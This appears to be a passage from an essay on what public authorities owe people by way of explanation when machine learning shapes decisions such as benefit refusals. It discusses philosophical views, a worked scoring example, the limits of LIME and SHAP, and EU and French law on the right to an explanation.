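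Machine learning can also breach the accessibility condition, and the different sources of opacity make one another worse. Beckman and his colleagues compare this to a trial in which the charge, the law, the evidence and the judge's identity are all secret. A defendant who knew the law might guess at the evidence, but has no basis for guessing when all four are secret. But they accept that officials never give reasons for some steps. A police officer who matches a driver's face to a licence does not explain how, so a camera that does the same job needs no explanation either. The harder case is a tool that replaces a step for which officials used to give reasons.

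They conclude that an opaque tool can be legitimate if it operates within public institutions based on reasons, a condition they consider both necessary and sufficient. The authority must give accessible reasons for introducing the tool, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use machine learning themselves.

This is hard to reconcile with their strict conditions. The office could publish excellent reasons for buying the software, let human judges hear appeals, and still send refused tenants a letter saying only that their score was too high. That would seem to satisfy the permissive conclusion, yet the tenants would have received no reasons specific to their cases. Beckman and his colleagues also say that the surrounding institutions must secure reason-giving and access, so perhaps they expect the appeal to supply the missing reasons. But tenants need reasons before then, to decide whether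 to appeal and what to dispute. Human judges would not help much if they deferred to the score.

The best way to reconcile the two positions is to allow the tool to be opaque but require the office to explain the refusal. The tenant would then be entitled to levels 2 and 3, and the public to the part of level 4 that explains why the office uses the software. The permissive conclusion alone would leave out level 3.

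### Why not just ask for accuracy?

Some philosophers think the concern with explanation is misplaced. Buijsman (2026) reviews their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Alex John London argues that doctors often use treatments whose workings nobody understands, and that choosing an explainable diagnostic tool over a more accurate one can leave patients undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan argues that auditors can detect discrimination from a system's results without examining how the model works. On this view, a benefits office should use whichever system makes the fewest mistakes.

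Lazar replies that if good results were sufficient, nobody would have grounds to overthrow a wise and kindly dictator. Lazar adds that the medical example does not carry over easily. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. Public authorities often lack both advantages. When a court detains a defendant because software predicts another arrest, nobody can observe what that defendant would have done if released. This part of the reply is weaker for benefits, since an office could investigate a random sample of claims and count the errors, although the sample would not show who had the right to set the threshold.

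Buijsman answers the objection on its own terms, arguing that an accurate tool does not guarantee accurate decisions. In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 percent of the time unaided and 53.9 percent with advice from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI assistant was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose assistant was 75 percent accurate, because they put in less effort.

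These experiments show that a tool's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of a mixed process, but not that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that current explanations of AI outputs usually don't give human decision-makers what they need. He proposes dividing the work differently, so that AI supports a decision that a person can explain without referring to the opaque output. He therefore requires level 3 but not level 5. The official who refuses the claim because of the bank transfers can explain the decision this way, unlike one who merely approves the software's recommendation.

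His experimental argument is limited because an office that cared only about results could respond to human error by removing the humans, if the software did better alone. An argument against that office has to be based on authority, equality or the tenant's ability to mount a defence.

### Whether human reasoning is any clearer

Another objection is that people's reasoning is opaque too. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Chomanski's example of judges who misreported what had influenced them supports this. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think people object to opaque algorithms because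 they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. That may explain why the public expects more transparency from machines than from people, but it doesn't settle whether the public is right to.

Lazar answers that the explanations he wants do not require knowing what an official privately thought. An office can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave and whether the official had the power to decide. This answer works for most of his list but less well for discrimination, where a hidden motive can matter a great deal. Comparing many similar cases may reveal discrimination that an individual's stated reasons do not show.

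Stating a reason for a decision can also influence a person's later decisions. In experiments on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely explained a choice they had never made. When participants chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended, so their explanations helped to predict their later choices even though they were false about the original one. Similarly, an official who tells one tenant that undocumented transfers count as income is under pressure to treat the next tenant the same way, and colleagues or a court can object if the official does not. When a program generates explanations for a separate scoring model, the explanations typically have no such effect on the model's later scores.

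Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people and still defends a higher standard for them. Human opacity is familiar, because human minds are broadly alike and have changed slowly. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for. That risk is a good reason to test each system closely, but not necessarily to examine its internal workings. A simple risk score that an office has used unchanged for ten years, with audited results, may be more predictable than a newly hired official. Hill's argument therefore supports strict demands at level 4 more clearly than at level 5.

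### Different decisions, different requirements

Lazar adjusts his requirements to the stakes. The political theorist Eva Erman builds her approach on the working hypothesis that different kinds of decision may need different criteria of legitimacy. In *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, an interview with Stockholm's Institute for Futures Studies, she describes a sliding scale from legislation, where she finds it very hard to see how AI could decide legitimately, to routine administration.

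Erman (2025), in *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that software following rules written by people might be sufficient for routine, low-stakes decisions if it is transparent and someone answers for it. Decisions that involve value judgments, sensitivity to context or large effects on society might need more public deliberation, and authorities cannot delegate them fully to machine learning without losing democratic legitimacy. She also worries that a few multinational companies are likely to build systems for a world market, and that public authorities will then apply them to local laws and populations that the systems may not fit.

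Her distinction puts different steps of the benefit case in different categories. Checking whether a form is complete is routine, and a tenant needs little beyond level 2 and a plain statement of what is missing. Deciding whether a transfer from a sister is income or a repaid loan takes judgment, so the tenant needs level 3. Setting the threshold means weighing missed errors against needless reviews, which is a value judgment even though it looks technical, so on Erman's approach it should be open to public scrutiny at level 4. Classifying a whole scheme as "low stakes" is therefore risky, because a single refusal can combine steps with different requirements.

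In *Automated Decision-Making and the Problem of Democratic Legitimacy*, Erman argues that when officials lose discretion, the people who design the system gain it. Erman thinks democratic legitimacy can survive this if the designers work within publicly accountable institutions, as with KROM, a system that Sweden developed publicly for its employment service. When discretion passes to a private vendor, as with Michigan's MiDAS, people find it harder to contest the rules, and responsibility is spread across agencies and contractors. Level 2 therefore has to extend beyond which official signed the decision to include who built discretion into the software.

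### Information that people can use

A reasonably competent citizen still has to find the information and make sense of it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a principle of familiarity to make this easier. Authorities would publish a plain-language rulebook for each important system, stating its purpose, the factors that predictably matter and the uses they have ruled out. They would keep the vocabulary stable and record every significant change. A short summary would serve most people and link to fuller material for journalists, campaigners and researchers, all in one public register with a predictable format. The author, Gilad Abiri, proposes a practical test of whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what the tool does in their lives and foresee results well enough to act.

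Layering makes sense because few people have reason to study a system they never encounter. The summary would give everyone levels 1 and 2 and an outline of level 4, and specialists could examine the rest of level 4. Abiri adds letters explaining the reasons for consequential decisions, which supply level 3. He also adds a prompt second look by an impartial reviewer who can see the material behind the decision. He does not require anyone to be able to dissect every output, so level 5 is again unnecessary.

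Abiri's aim is still perceived legitimacy, however, and some of his own evidence shows how much that can differ from the right to rule. He cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which the form of law alone raised perceived legitimacy even for censorship of online speech, without guarantees of rights or independent courts. A clear rulebook contributes to normative legitimacy only if it is accurate and lets readers discover when something is wrong. Abiri recognizes part of this danger, warning against documents that no longer match practice and appeals that never change anything.

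Canada's federal register of AI systems is a test of this idea. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) finds that this kind of disclosure risks making the public responsible for holding authorities to account without giving people the visibility or institutional means to do it. The risk is greatest when scrutiny ends with the register instead of starting there. The tenant could start from an entry on the scoring software only if the refusal letter included the fact that the software had scored the claim, because otherwise the tenant would have no reason to look it up.

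## How comprehensibility, lawfulness and justifiability relate

Understanding a decision does not make it lawful or justifiable. A tenant who finds out everything about a benefit refusal may learn that the office broke the law or followed a pointless rule. "Justifiable" here means that good reasons exist for the refusal itself. A decision can also be lawful without being justifiable, or the reverse. The eight versions of the benefit case below cover every combination of comprehensibility, lawfulness and justifiability.

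| Comprehensible | Lawful | Justifiable | Version of the benefit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The letter lists four transfers from the tenant's sister and cites the income rule. The transfers are wages for work in her shop and put the tenant over the limit. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The letter is just as clear, but the sister was repaying a loan. The rules count every regular payment as income, even the tenant's own money coming back. |
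| Yes | No | Yes | The transfers are wages and exceed the limit, but the official refused the claim without the hearing that the rules guarantee. |
| Yes | No | No | The letter states that the office refuses claimants of the tenant's nationality. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The transfers are wages and the official followed every rule, but the letter reads only "Refused: code 17". |
| No | Yes | No | The letter reads "Refused: code 17". A document arrived an hour late because the office's website had failed, and the rules allow no exceptions. |
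| No | No | Yes | Software refuses the claim and sends the same letter, although the law reserves refusals for officials. The transfers are wages and exceed the limit. |
| No | No | No | The software does the same to a tenant who has no income at all. |

The last four tenants receive identical letters. One has no grounds for complaint and another has lost a home to an illegal mistake, but neither can tell which position they are in. Comprehensibility matters to lawfulness and justifiability mainly because it lets the people affected check for them, although it does not create them.

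The three are also linked more directly. Where the law obliges an authority to give reasons, an unintelligible letter may itself be unlawful. A known rule also provides part of a justification because people can plan around it, though the harm from a bad enough rule outweighs that benefit. And a justification often depends on how well the software works. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail to meet demands of fairness or legitimacy too. If the score finds errors no better than a lottery would, the office cannot defend reviewing this tenant by saying the claim looked risky.

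### Whether good reasons are enough

A lawful and justified refusal can be incomprehensible, so an authority might concentrate on having good reasons and stop trying to explain how its software works. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) defends this approach. It separates motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anybody. For example, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has a contagious disease and finds donating easier than seeing his doctor. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since donating blood to find this out puts patients at risk.

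Babic and colleagues think an explanation of a decision ought to supply motivating reasons, which nobody can extract from a complex model. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can debate without examining how the model works. They also argue that trust doesn't require understanding. Like Alex John London, they cite medicine, where people take paracetamol without knowing how it works because they trust the trials and agencies behind it. Understanding can even destroy trust. A simple, open formula for allocating organs would lose public confidence once people noticed that it penalised drivers of red sports cars.

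Their closest comparison is with appeals in American federal courts. Appeal judges usually accept the trial court's findings of fact and ask whether the trial judge made a legal error or gave unsound reasons. They do not investigate whether she really ruled as she did because she used to be a prosecutor.

This comparison supports their view less than it first appears to. A trial judge gives her own reasons, whereas somebody else has to write the justification for a model's output. The appeal court can accept the facts without re-examining them because a trial has already tested them, but the facts may be what the tenant disputes. Babic and colleagues also admit that a court would want to know if the judge had taken a bribe, so how a decision was made can matter even when the stated reasons are good.

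One of Babic and colleagues' own examples also supports this. In a queue of 100 patients waiting for organs, all 50 white patients, who are older and in poor health, stand ahead of all 50 Black patients, who are young and healthy. Babic and colleagues find this very hard to justify. But they consider the possibility that coin flips produced the order, and they think a random process could be justifiable for something like scarce vaccines in an emergency. Nobody could use that defence without knowing how the queue was produced.

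Lazar argues that "mere justification", his term for a statement of why an act was permissible, covers only what power is used for. It does not show how an authority reached a result or what right it had to decide. His publicity requirement covers both, and it also applies to unjustified decisions, when people may need an explanation most. Babic and colleagues could accept part of this, because they allow a justification to appeal to the process as well as the outcome. But such a justification is only as good as the evidence that the office followed the process. Their view therefore requires more explanation than their conclusion suggests, though mostly at levels 2 and 4. This does not undermine their case against demanding level 5, the model's inner workings.

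### Reasons that people can use and accept

An office may have good reasons for a refusal, but they don't help a tenant contest it if they stay in the office's files. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The right to explanation*, bases her argument on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Josef K., the defendant in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns the charge or the procedure. Teachers in Washington, D.C. had a milder version of this problem when a complex, proprietary model contributed to decisions to fire them and nobody could explain its results.

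In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that an interest becomes a right only if it is weighty, widespread and under threat, if the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and if the burden is tolerable. She thinks explanations pass this test in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as a benefits office. The office would owe a tenant who claims benefits an explanation of how its rules produce results and what reasons support them. She adds that people should be able to consult experts, free of charge, who can explain what drives results across the whole population. On her argument, a justification can give good reasons for refusing the claim but leave out which rule and which facts the office actually used, and the tenant needs to know these to find a mistake.

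Karlan and Kugelberg reject most versions of this right in *No right to an explanation*, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. According to Huang and Grote, such critics object that the right demands far more transparency than public policy, or even good science, usually provides. Huang and Grote reply that the critics' alternatives, such as having independent institutions establish that a model is safe, give the individual no role. The critics' objection is also much weaker for an official's reasons than for a model's workings, since the official had to identify a ground for refusal before refusing.

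In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) argues that justifications should appeal to principles citizens share and exclude controversial claims they might reasonably reject, a democratic ideal called public reason. The office could defend its scoring as a way to pay the right people, but not by appealing to a belief that people who often move are untrustworthy. Pamuk objects that this treats citizens as passive recipients of justifications, because it judges reasons by a rational standard that politics cannot challenge. She prefers reasons that officials defend in public and opponents can attack, even partisan ones. Lazar leans the same way, since he thinks having the reasons on public record probably matters more than whether they meet the standard of public reason. Public reason can still exclude prejudice against people who often move, even if it cannot settle the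 threshold.

### Four accounts of one refusal

Numbers make it easier to see what each kind of reason contributes. Suppose the office's software uses this formula:

score = 0.20 + 0.22 × (moved home in the past year) + 0.18 × (income varies from month to month) + 0.12 × (document missing from the claim)

Each factor counts as 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. All three apply to the tenant, so the score is 0.20 + 0.22 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.72. The bank transfers do not affect the score because the official found them only during the review. The office could give the tenant any of these explanations.

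| Account | What the office could write | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | "If you had not moved home in the past year, your score would have been 0.50 and we would not have reviewed your claim." | What would have prevented the review? | Whether a move is a good reason for suspicion, and why the official refused the claim |
| Attribution | "Every claim starts at 0.20. Your move added 0.22, your varying income 0.18 and the missing document 0.12." | How much did each factor add to the score? | Whether the factors deserve those weights, and why the official refused the claim |
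| Legal reason | "The rules count regular payments as income. Four transfers from your sister put you over the limit." | On what ground did the office refuse the claim? | Why the office examined this claim, and whether the rule is fair |
| System-level justification | "The council approved scoring so that we could find wrong payments without reviewing everyone. Last year we reviewed 2,000 of 10,000 claims and found errors in 600. A random check of the rest found errors in 3 percent." | Why does the office use scoring, and does it work? | Whether this refusal was correct |

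Neither account of the score includes the transfers. The tenant could understand the software completely and still not know why the official refused the claim. The legal reason leaves out the software and would read the same if the office had none.

The counterfactual in the table is one of several. With a steady income, the tenant would have scored 0.54 and also avoided the review. Supplying the missing document would have lowered the score to exactly 0.60, which still leads to a review, although the attribution correctly lists the document as a factor. Many counterfactuals can be true at once, which Huang and Grote discuss as the "Rashomon problem", so the office can choose which one to send. It could truthfully write that a steady income and a complete file would have brought the score down to 0.42, which would make the review look like the tenant's own fault.

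Pamuk sees that choice as a form of power. A counterfactual gives people more power to get what they want. For example, an applicant for a residence permit might learn from it to keep more money in the bank. But it also gives the state more power over them, as in her example of parents trying to keep their child. When people comply, they fit the model's patterns better, which makes the model more accurate and the system harder to reform.

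Her criticism applies to counterfactuals used as advice for next time, which the technical literature calls recourse. Contesting a past decision requires different counterfactuals. For example, a counterfactual about nationality is useless as advice because tenants cannot change their nationality at will. But if a tenant's score would have been below 0.60 with another nationality, the tenant has strong evidence of discrimination.

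### How LIME and SHAP can mislead

The attribution in the table is exact because the formula only adds the factors' contributions together. A model that combines hundreds of factors in more complicated ways has no such list of contributions. Developers therefore use post hoc methods, which build a simpler account of an output after the model has produced it. LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used.

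LIME generates many artificial claims that resemble the tenant's, runs them through the model, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation. But as Babic and colleagues point out, a straight line can match a curve at one point without matching it elsewhere. Suppose a more complex model's score rises with working hours up to 20 a week and then falls. For a tenant who works 18 hours, LIME may indicate that longer hours raise the score, although a full-time job would lower it. If LIME draws its artificial claims from a wider range, it may indicate that hours hardly matter.

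SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues illustrate the method with a shared taxi. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob, so the ride costs 10 dollars if she calls first, 15 if he does, and 20 once both have joined. Alice adds 10 dollars when she is first and 5 when she is second, so her share is the average, 7.50 dollars. The same calculation gives Bob a share of 12.50 dollars. SHAP treats the factors in a model as the passengers and the score as the fare.

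This division can be mathematically correct and still mislead. For example, a model might start every claim at 0.20 and add 0.52 only if a tenant has *both* moved recently and had a varying income. The tenant again scores 0.72, and each of the two factors receives a share of 0.26. From those shares, a reader would expect a tenant who had moved but had a steady income to score 0.46, but the model would give that tenant 0.20.

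*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) concludes that LIME and SHAP cannot support a genuine challenge, because people who challenge their explanations are challenging an approximation of the model. It also argues that an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none, because it creates a false impression of transparency. The first conclusion is too strong for simple models. SHAP would recover the exact contribution of each of the three factors in the office's original formula if the starting point were a claim with none of them. But an office with such a formula could publish it instead. People turn to these methods because of complex models, for which the methods are least dependable.

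### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Even a faithful explanation may be of little use to the person who receives it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Edwards and Veale for the point that an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if people cannot use it to contest or correct a decision. It adds that people in India may be reading it in a second language on a basic phone.

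In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the common methods for explaining AI decisions would not prove a decision wrong, even to an expert. They examine counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (which looks for facts sufficient to keep a model's result the same). They ask what follows when one of these explanations conflicts with common sense, assuming for the sake of argument that common sense is right.

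If a counterfactual shows that an almost identical claim would have escaped review, and the two claims deserve the same treatment, the model has misclassified one of them. But the misclassified claim may be the one that would have escaped. A conflict with LIME proves even less, because a score can be inaccurate and still fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the tenant's 0.72 should have been 0.65, the office would have reviewed the claim anyway. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that these explanations reveal at most an error somewhere among similar cases. Most models make such errors, so evidence of one can start a challenge but not decide it.

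They propose other evidence that could. The simplest is a mistake in the data. If the tenant actually moved three years ago, correcting the record lowers the score to 0.50. Another is relevant information that the original decision left out, such as a written agreement showing that the sister was repaying a loan.

Their remaining proposal, predictive multiplicity, relies on disagreement between equally good models, which also concerns Lazar. Suppose developers train 100 models by the same process, and 70 place the tenant above the threshold and 30 below it. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong. If the office has no reason to prefer its own model and the data are correct, the chance that its model misjudged this tenant is at least 30 percent. That is a good reason to re-examine the case, but it does not show that the claim should have passed.

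When software and an official share a decision, this evidence bears on different steps. Proof that the tenant moved three years ago undermines the reason for the review, but the transfers may still be income. The loan agreement defeats the refusal but does not change the score. A tenant who knows about only one step may therefore appeal against the wrong one. Huang and Grote recognise that a human decision-maker complicates a challenge in this way, but they set the problem aside by assuming full automation.

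Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they require only evidence of a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues want grounds for overturning the decision. They also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave out. But the person affected must receive the right counterfactual. A model might treat a claimant no better if she were white, or if she were a man, but better if she were a white man. Checking every such combination soon takes a lot of resources, and the authority has little incentive to search for evidence against itself.

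Both papers therefore propose letting people test a limited number of changes on the model themselves. Huang and Grote would add case workers who know which questions to ask, since people may not realise which facts about their lives matter. They accept a cap on the number of tests, because unlimited access could expose private information or let someone reconstruct the model. For errors in the data, they recommend showing people their records and asking whether they are correct, which takes far fewer resources.

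### Justifying the whole system

A scoring system can treat every claim as its designers intended and still be a bad system, so correcting individual mistakes is not enough. Pamuk thinks publishing everything about the model is also inadequate, because it includes technical details that few people can follow and omits the interpretation that would make them useful. Citizens then depend on experts, often from the companies that built the software, who can choose what to emphasise. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about its tool for screening reports of child maltreatment and invited outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk finds that officials have not defended its underlying trade-offs in a public forum.

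She lists five things that an authority could justify. In the benefit case they are:

1. The individual result: why the office refused this tenant.
2. The decision rule: why a recent move adds 0.22 to the score.
3. The goal: why the software looks for overpaid tenants and not, say, for underpaid ones.
4. The training: which past claims the developers used, and how well the software finds errors.
5. The effects on society: which groups gain from the system and which ones bear the reviews.

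Counterfactuals and technical disclosure focus on the individual result and the decision rule. Pamuk wants governments to focus on the system's goal, training and effects. This would let citizens judge whether the system serves a purpose they accept, though it may not make the link between a move and an error any more intuitive.

She illustrates the difference with "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. Under it, AI searches foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. From a counterfactual, a student would learn which phrases to delete to keep a visa, which would discourage lawful speech. A list of the most heavily weighted phrases might suggest bias without showing whether there was any. A system-level justification would have to include how the developers defined support for terrorism, whose speech they used as examples,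 and how many wrongly revoked visas the government would accept to avoid missing one sympathiser.

Pamuk thinks the standards for judging these answers should come from politics as well as existing law. A machine learning system can change who gains and who loses, much as a new budget rule does, so she thinks citizens should judge it as they would a new policy. She criticises Lazar for relying on procedural requirements. In her assessment, the algorithm that set British A-level grades in 2020 met those requirements and broke no law, but still treated good students at large state schools unfairly.

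The office's statement in the table would help citizens judge the software. Reviews of high-scoring claims found errors in 30 percent of them, ten times the rate in the random check, so the software does pick out claims that are more likely to contain errors. But the statement omits which tenants bear the burden of the reviews. Under the formula, every tenant whose claim reaches 0.60 has both moved recently and had a varying income. Suppose that seasonal workers, who often fit that description, made 2,000 of the 10,000 claims but faced 900 of the 2,000 reviews. Officials found errors in 162 of those 900 claims, or 18 percent, compared with 438 of the other 1,100, or 40 percent. This suggests that a move and a varying income are weaker signs of error for seasonal workers than for other tenants, and that the formula subjects seasonal workers to many needless reviews. A tenants' association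 could use these figures to demand a change without reading any code or opening anyone's file.

The same figures would not help a tenant whose sister was repaying a loan. Pamuk leaves violations of individual rights to the courts, but this tenant cannot prepare a case without knowing which payments the official counted as income.

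## What the law requires authorities to explain to the person affected

In much of Europe, rules that predate machine learning require a benefits office to tell a tenant which payments the official counted as income. Newer rules on data protection and AI add duties to explain the software, but some of these don't apply when an official takes a real part in the decision. The law does not settle what makes a decision legitimate, because it can require too little. But legislators and judges have had to weigh how much a person needs to know against the burden on authorities, which philosophers can more easily set aside.

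### The duty to give reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the same duty in the right to good administration. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has long held that the reasons must allow those affected to see why the institution acted, so that they can decide whether to challenge the decision, and must allow a court to review it. The institution need not discuss every fact or point of law, and how much it has to write depends on the context.

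National law governs most decisions about benefits and school places. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 requires a clarifying statement of reasons for any decision likely to affect someone's situation more than trivially. The statement must give the provisions the authority applied and the decisive circumstances. An authority may omit the reasons when they are obviously unnecessary, for example when it grants everything the applicant asked for, or in some other cases, such as when the matter is urgent. The Act also lets authorities automate decisions, and it does not lower the standard for reasons when they do.

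A letter reading only "Refused: code 17" would breach the Swedish rule. A letter that cited the income rule and listed the four transfers would probably satisfy it, even without mentioning software, because the transfers were the decisive circumstance. So the duty to give reasons covers level 2 (who decided, and under what law) and the official's half of level 3 (the reasons in one's own case), but it may not cover level 1 (knowing that the office used AI).

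### The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Duties to explain the software come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Scholars disputed for years whether this gave people a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal scholars expect from explanations under the GDPR, treats an explanation as legally valid only if people can understand it, because they need to understand it to exercise their other rights.

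The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found this information inadequate, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered that the agency had done enough.

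CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

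The Court of Justice started from what a person needs in order to contest a decision. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and in plain language, and it had to let her understand which of her data the agency had used. A complex formula alone, or a description of every step, is not concise and intelligible enough to meet that standard. The agency must explain the system even if it is complex.

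The Court suggested that one solution could be to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not specify which changes it must cover.

The words "actually applied" mean that the agency cannot give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. If the agency had shown CK one result and given the operator another, it also had to explain the difference. The judgment thus requires a true account of how a result came about, which Babic and colleagues think a good justification does not need. But CK did not gain a general right to verify that account herself. She can check her own data for mistakes, but the expert's comparison scores would involve other people's data, so a court or regulator would have to decide whether she could see the scores.

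An organisation that considers part of an explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. That decision cannot deny the person all information. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because national law cannot settle the outcome in advance. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

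### From a credit agency to a benefits office

Dun & Bradstreet is a private firm, but the GDPR binds public authorities too. In *Legal framework for the use of artificial intelligence and automated decision-making*, Tombal, Willem and De Terwangne (2022) describe European administrations that use AI as subject to both data protection law and the principles of administrative law. A benefits office whose software refused claims by itself would therefore owe claimants the explanation that CK won. It could not withhold it by citing its supplier's trade secrets, so in practice it would need a contract that obliges the supplier to provide the information.

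The Court's reasoning applies less directly to public authorities. It relied heavily on the right to contest an automated decision, which Article 22 expressly guarantees when an organisation relies on a contract or consent. An authority usually relies on a statute that permits automated decisions, and Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that statute. However, the right to information in Article 15 covers both situations, and the recital calls for an explanation "in any case". National law can restrict access to protect interests such as tax collection or social security, provided the restriction is proportionate and respects the essence of the right. A legislature might use this power to keep fraud indicators confidential. A separate directive governs police use of personal data to investigate crime.

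When an authority refuses a claim for benefits, it has to name the legal rule under which it did so, whatever part software played in the decision. A credit agency owes less in this respect, since it does not have to show that a legal rule entitled it to give someone a low score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend many of the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. Data protection authorities have read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, and *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Commission tried to change that reading. Rijo also reports that the proposal would let organisations refuse abusive requests for access or charge for them. People like CK use access requests to obtain an explanation, and the campaign group Liberties objects that this limit on requests would make it harder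 for people to see their own data.

The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, according to White (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until those negotiations succeed, Articles 15 and 22 remain as adopted in 2016.

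### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. The right applies when the deployer bases its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, as well as certain uses in policing, migration and education. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right also covers decisions that software and officials share.

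The right also applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can create exceptions, and the right does not apply where other EU law already provides it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that this last limit excludes consumer credit, because a consumer credit directive provides its own right to an explanation.

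Whether Article 86 applies to the tenant depends largely on the words "on the basis of". The office could argue that it doesn't apply because the official refused the claim on the basis of the bank transfers. The tenant could reply that no official would have studied the bank statements without the score. The tenant's reading fits the article's purpose better, since an explanation of a system's role in a procedure should include its role in choosing whom to investigate. But the text also allows the office's reading, under which people flagged for review by many systems would have no right to an explanation.

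The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for the systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

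But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so an office could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027. The tenant could answer that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III. Even if the tenant is right, suppliers do not yet have to provide the technical documentation that would help an office explain its software. Deployers' duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them is also postponed, so the right to an explanation takes effect before anyone has to give the notice that would prompt a person to use it.

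### Systems that rewrite their own rules

In France, authorities may use some systems only if they can explain them. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed authorities to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, because the law included safeguards. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must tell the person the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. If the person appeals, the authority must decide again without relying exclusively on the algorithm.

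The Council added that the authority must have enough control over the algorithm to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to their case. It concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of a decision. This does not rule out all machine learning, because a model that is trained once, tested and then left unchanged does not revise its own rules. Such a model still could not be the sole basis of a decision if the authority could not explain how the model reached its result.

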